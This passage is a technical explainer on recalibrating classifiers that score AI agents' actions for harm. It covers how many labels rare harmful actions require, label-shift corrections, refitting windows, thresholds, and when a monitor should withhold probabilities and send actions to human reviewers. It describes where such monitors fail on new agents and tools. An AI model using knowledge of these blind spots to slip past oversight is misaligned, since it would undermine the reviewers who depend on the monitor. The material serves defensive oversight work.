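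The multiplier of 4.20 also depends on how the software treats rounded probabilities. Khan and Misri logged probabilities to four decimals, and 99% of the 12-option answers had at least one option recorded as exactly 0. Replacing these zeros with 0.000000001 gives a multiplier of 4.20, while replacing them with 0.00005 gives 2.25. The group average after refitting was almost the same either way. An operator can avoid the problem by saving the logits.

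Khan and Misri then left out each of their seven test sets in turn and refit the temperature on the other six. The group average fell only to 0.099. The refit lowered the ECE on five sets but raised it on two, from 0.058 to 0.092 on the questions in 12 languages and from 0.143 to 0.156 on ratings of urgency. On the language questions, Laya's shipped confidence was already close to its accuracy. The other sets included hardware and sentiment questions on which Laya was underconfident, so the fitted temperature probably raised its confidence on the language questions too much.

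The yes/no questions may explain most of the difference between 0.073 and 0.099. All 25 are in one set, so when that set is left out, no labels remain for fitting their temperature. If Khan and Misri then kept the shipped temperature, as their code does for groups with fewer than ten labels, this alone adds about 0.021 to the average. An operator has the same problem when a new agent introduces a tool that nobody has labelled.

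They repeated both tests on 33 models, 30 of which were variants of one training recipe. Refitting helped 31 of the 33 with random splits but only 21 when a whole set was left out.

A map fitted on old data can still remove part of the error on changed data. On texts that Khan and Misri converted to capital letters, a histogram map fitted on the original texts lowered the group average from 0.260 to 0.169, and one fitted on the capitalized texts lowered it to 0.116.

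### How many labels a refit needs

Khan and Misri also limited the number of labels per group and tested how many each map needed to bring the group average below 65% of its shipped value, or about 0.093. Temperature scaling needed 10 labels per group, Platt scaling 20, histogram binning 40 and isotonic regression 80. Platt scaling overtook temperature scaling at 40 labels and reached 0.046 at the highest limit of 320, while temperature scaling levelled off at 0.078. The yes/no group never had more than about 20 questions for fitting, so the results at higher limits mainly reflect the larger groups.

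These figures do not apply to rare positives. A positive here is a correct answer, and 69% of the answers were correct, so even ten labeled answers included about three incorrect ones. If 0.5% of actions are harmful, ten randomly chosen actions include no harmful ones 95% of the time.

With rare positives, the number of positives matters more than the number of labels. To expect 20 of them at a base rate of 0.5%, an operator needs

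20 / 0.005 = 4,000 random labels

The number of positives varies by chance, so the operator needs about 5,600 labels to be 95% sure of getting at least 20. Stratified labelling finds positives with far fewer labels, but the fit then has to use the sampling weights.

With 20 positives in a random sample, the estimated base rate has a relative standard error of 1/√20, or 22%. That is precise enough to correct scores that are wrong by a factor of three, but not scores that are wrong by 10%. Twenty positives are also very few for fitting a recalibration map with many steps. Ten equal-mass bins would have an average of two positives each, and most of the 20 would be in the top bins.

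Small samples can also produce extreme maps. Isotonic regression returned exactly 0 or 1 for every yes/no question in the Laya test. On rare positives, it returns 0 for any low-scoring group without a positive, giving those actions zero probability of being harmful. Platt scaling can fail when the few positives nearly all score above the negatives. The best-fitting slope then grows without limit, and in one group it reached almost 80,000. Khan and Misri prevented this by limiting the size of each fitting step and adding a small penalty that pulls the slope towards 1.

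### How the number of bins should grow

Histogram binning involves a trade-off between noise and detail. In *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, Sun, Song and Hero measure both with one quantity. If r(s) is the true positive rate at score s and g(s) is the map's output, the risk of the map is

E[(g(s) − r(s))²] = calibration risk + sharpness risk

The calibration risk is the mean squared gap between each output and the true rate among the items that receive it. The sharpness risk is the information lost when items with different true rates receive the same output.

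With n labels and B equal-mass bins, each bin has n/B labels, so the variance of its estimated rate is proportional to B/n. Each bin also covers a fraction 1/B of the traffic. If the true rate rises with the score and never jumps, it can vary within a bin by at most a constant times 1/B, and squaring this gives 1/B². Ignoring constants and a logarithm, the total risk is at most of order

B/n + 1/B²

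The derivative with respect to B is 1/n − 2/B³, which is zero at B = (2n)^(1/3). The best number of bins therefore grows in proportion to the cube root of the number of labels, and the risk falls as n^(−2/3). An operator with eight times as many labels should use twice as many bins and can expect a quarter of the risk.

This formula can't give the number of bins directly because the constants matter too much. For 4,000 labels it gives 20 bins, which would average one positive each at a base rate of 0.5%. The guarantee is also weak for rare positives because it has to hold for the noisiest possible labels. With 4,000 labels, ten bins and 90% confidence, the full bound on root mean squared calibration error is 0.089, almost 18 times the base rate.

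An operator can use the same labelled items to choose the bin edges and to estimate the rate in each bin, as Gupta and Ramdas (2021) prove in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*. This works because, once the edges are fixed at particular scores from the sorted list, the items between two edges behave like independent draws from that part of the traffic. An earlier guarantee required separate items for the edges and the rates. Gupta and Ramdas calculate that, with ten bins, it needed about 17,500 items to bound the error at 0.1 with 90% probability, and they call this conservative. With 1,000 items from a credit dataset, the corrected probability was within 0.05 of the observed rate for about 79% of test cases when all the items were used for both purposes, compared with 63% when they were split. Testing the finished map still requires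 labels that weren't used to fit it.

### Correcting the base rate with few labels

If only the base rate has changed, the operator can reuse the old labels. Sun, Song and Hero fit a histogram map on the old traffic, then adjust its output with the odds formula for label shift. The new labels are needed only to estimate the new base rate, so a small sample is enough. The number of new labels needed to bring the risk below ε is proportional to 1/ε with this method and to ε^(−3/2) with a new map. Reducing the risk to a hundredth therefore takes 100 times as many new labels with this method and 1,000 times as many with a new map.

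They tested the method in a simulation where the base rate fell from 50% to 10%, with 1,000 old labels and 100 new ones:

| Correction | Calibration risk | Sharpness risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map fitted on old labels | 0.016 | 0.0032 | 0.019 |
| Map fitted on new labels | 0.0020 | 0.049 | 0.051 |
| Base-rate formula alone | 0.026 | 0 | 0.026 |
| Old map, then base-rate formula | 0.0002 | 0.0032 | 0.0034 |

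The map fitted on the new labels is fairly well calibrated but has the highest total risk. With 100 labels, the cube-root rule allows only four or five bins, so the top bin combines near-certain positives with doubtful cases. The two-stage method keeps the finer bins from the old data. But the simulation satisfies the label-shift assumption by construction, so it doesn't show how well the method works on a real new agent.

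Even this correction needs many new labels when positives are rare. The part of the error bound that depends on the new labels is inversely proportional to the expected number of positives among them. At a base rate of 0.5%, the theorem needs about 27,000 new labels to guarantee anything with 90% probability. In practice, 20 positives are enough to estimate the odds factor to within about 22%, if the old base rate is known precisely.

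### Estimating the base rate without labels

The average score is a poor estimate of a new base rate. Ziegler and Czyż (2019), in *Unsupervised Recalibration*, prove that, under label shift, the average of a calibrated yes/no classifier's scores moves toward the new base rate but doesn't reach it. In the earlier example where all scores were 0.2 or 0.8, the average on the new traffic was 39.2%, while the base rate under label shift was 20%.

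The correct estimate uses how each class scored in the old data. Suppose 60% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones scored above 0.5. If the base rate is now π′, the share of new actions above 0.5 is

q = 0.60 π′ + 0.01 (1 − π′), so π′ = (q − 0.01) / 0.59

Ziegler and Czyż use several score intervals instead of one cut-off and choose the base rate that makes the observed counts most likely. They also pull this estimate towards the old base rate, which helps when there is little new traffic.

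The experiment used photographs of beetles and butterflies and a classifier calibrated on equal numbers of each. Only 11% of the new photographs showed beetles. The classifier's average score was between 23% and 27%, while the recalibration method estimated the share of beetles at 17% at most. On the sharpest images, the correction raised accuracy from 87.9% to 92.6% and reduced the squared calibration error from 0.032 to 0.001.

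When positives are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the share of harmless actions that score above 0.5. Suppose the new agent's true base rate is 0.5%, but 1.5% of its harmless actions score above 0.5 instead of 1%, because it does more system administration. Then q is 1.79%, and the formula gives a base rate of 1.3%, almost three times the true rate. If only 0.7% of its harmless actions score above 0.5, the estimate is practically zero. Collecting more unlabelled traffic reduces the random error in these estimates but doesn't correct the bias.

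Ziegler and Czyż also warn against applying the method to groups for which the classifier is already biased. If a classifier gives one agent's actions high scores because that agent's logs resemble those of a riskier agent, the method estimates a higher base rate from those scores and raises them further.

The opposite error, missing a higher base rate, is also possible. In the invented report on three regions, the new agent has a higher base rate than the familiar agents but the same mean score and the same share of actions above the threshold, so an estimate based on either figure would miss the difference.

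### How much recent traffic to use

Online advertising is a test case with millions of automatic labels, because each displayed advertisement is either clicked or not. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, used 40.4 million displays from ten days in 2014, and 17% of the displays led to a click. Liu trained a logistic regression and two neural networks on five days of data, tested them on each of the next four days, then repeated this with the training window moved forward by a day.

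The calibration error didn't grow steadily with time. For the logistic regression, the average ECE on the four test days was 0.0091, 0.0116, 0.0082 and 0.0057 with the first training window, and 0.0095, 0.0099, 0.0073 and 0.0107 with the second. A refitting schedule based on steady growth in the error would therefore have been mistimed.

Liu then fitted Platt and isotonic maps on the six hours before each test period. This usually helped where the original model was clearly miscalibrated. In the best case, the ECE fell by 61%, from 0.0098 to 0.0038. But across three rounds of training, refitting made the ECE worse in 14 to 17 of 48 cases. In the worst case, it rose from 0.0054 to 0.0112.

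The six hours contained about a million displays, so a lack of labels did not cause that failure. The logistic regression's scores were too low by 0.0071 on average during those hours, so the map raised them. The following day, the original scores were too high by 0.0031, and the map raised them further. The fitting data came from one evening, while the test covered a whole day with a different mix of users and sites.

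Refitting on longer periods of data helped up to a point. Among 36 cases with fixed test days, refitting on six hours of data did harm in 13 to 17 cases, on twelve hours in 3 to 5, and on twenty-four hours in 9 to 11. Liu couldn't establish why a full day did worse than half a day.

Liu also drew a random 5% of the displays from the twelve hours, about as many as in a single hour. Maps fitted on this sample achieved 88% of the improvement that maps fitted on all twelve hours did, whereas maps fitted on one complete hour achieved almost none. Displays from the same hour share that hour's conditions, much as actions from the same run share a task. An operator who can label only 4,000 actions should therefore draw them from many days and runs rather than from one busy afternoon.

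Liu could not reliably tell when to refit by checking the fitting data first. With the second training window, refitting only when the ECE in the preceding six hours was high gave an average ECE of 0.0082, compared with 0.0081 for always using isotonic regression and 0.0083 for never refitting. Ten days of click data are not enough to determine the best refitting schedule for agent traffic, but they show that a large, recent sample can still be misleading.

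### Thresholds instead of probabilities

An operator who only needs to decide which actions to escalate can choose a threshold on the raw score in each region. Khan and Misri compared this with refitting by letting Laya answer automatically above a cut-off chosen for an error rate of 10%. With a single cut-off on the shipped probabilities, Laya answered 6.9% of the questions, and 13.0% of its answers were wrong. With a single cut-off after refitting, it answered 46.3%, and 10.5% of its answers were wrong. Separate cut-offs for each group on the shipped probabilities did almost as well: Laya answered 45.4% of the questions, and 10.3% of its answers were wrong.

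The results are close because most of the gain comes from treating the groups separately. Within a group of yes/no questions, every cut-off on the temperature-scaled score matches a cut-off on the raw score. When questions have more than two options, temperature scaling can change the order of some items.

An operator can set a regional threshold without a recalibration map, but the threshold doesn't provide probabilities. The operator therefore can't add up scores to predict the number of harmful actions, and has to choose a new threshold if the loss from missing a harmful action changes.

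Neither approach met the 10% target reliably. Over ten random splits, the refitted probabilities never met it and the separate cut-offs met it four times. Choosing the lowest cut-off that meets the target on the labelled items favours cut-offs whose error looks small by chance. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) tested this kind of choice on Laya and Jev, and found that accuracy fell below the promised level in 147 of 190 evaluations. Learn then Test, a procedure that accepts a cut-off only if a statistical test supports the promised accuracy, met that level in all 190 but failed in some later tests on new items.

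Brom also uses a simpler rule based on a lower limit for the accuracy, which implies a minimum number of labelled items. Suppose every accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally plausible beforehand, and all n labelled items above the threshold turn out to be right. The probability that the true accuracy is below 95% is then 0.95^(n+1). For this to be at most 5%,

n + 1 ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, so n = 58

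Supporting a promise of 95% accuracy at this confidence level takes at least 58 accepted items, all classified correctly. If one is classified incorrectly, the minimum rises to 92. A classifier with a true accuracy of 97% would get 58 in a row right only 17% of the time, so an operator should plan for more than the minimum.

The promise has to be stricter when harm is rare, because if 0.5% of all actions are harmful, approving everything already gives 99.5% accuracy. To promise that at most 0.1% of automatically approved actions are harmful, the operator needs 2,994 labelled actions from below the threshold, none of them harmful.

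A threshold also needs to be tested in each region. Brom used English requests to choose a threshold for Jev that was supposed to give 95% accuracy, but it reached that accuracy in only 8 of 51 other language settings.

In a region without labels, the classifier can abstain and pass every action to a reviewer, as Khan and Misri's code does for any group without a threshold. Those reviews also supply the missing labels, although at a base rate of 0.5% it takes about 4,000 reviews to find 20 harmful actions. If reviewers can't check everything, the operator can use the scores only to rank actions and send reviewers the highest-scoring ones first. This requires no calibration, but the ranking may be worse on a new agent, and the operator still can't tell how much harm remains among the unreviewed actions.

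### Keep, shift, refit or withhold

The operator has four options for each region. The minimum of 20 positives is a rule of thumb based on the 22% standard error, and an operator who needs more precision should raise the minimum.

| Decision | When to choose it |
|---|---|
| Keep the shipped map | The ECE is close to its chance floor, and the confidence intervals rule out errors large enough to change a decision. |
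| Shift the base rate | The sample has at least 20 positives, and multiplying all odds by one factor makes the predicted counts match the observed ones both above and below the threshold. |
| Refit | An error remains after the shift, and there are at least 20 positives for a Platt map, or about 20 per bin for a histogram. The improvement holds in cross-fitting and on a source left out. |
| Withhold probabilities | The sample has too few positives, the ranking is little better than chance, or the new map fails on the source left out. |

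In the invented report, the operator can keep the shipped map for the familiar agents, which showed no sign of miscalibration.

For the new agent, the scores predict 12 harmful actions above the threshold and 12 below it, but the labels show 15 and 25. If the 20 high scores are all near 0.6 and the rest are small, multiplying all odds by 2.1 brings the predictions close to both counts, so a constant shift in log-odds is enough. The operator can keep escalating actions with at least a 30% probability of harm by lowering the threshold on the original score from 0.30 to about 0.17.

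This factor comes from the labels and doesn't prove that a label shift occurred. If the new agent's harmful and harmless actions scored like those of the familiar agents, about 29 of its 2,000 actions would be above the threshold, but only 20 are. The operator should therefore check the factor on newly labelled actions before relying on it.

The new tool type has only 4 harmful actions, so the operator should withhold probabilities for it and send its actions to reviewers. At the observed rate of 0.8%, reaching 20 positives will take about 2,000 more random labels.
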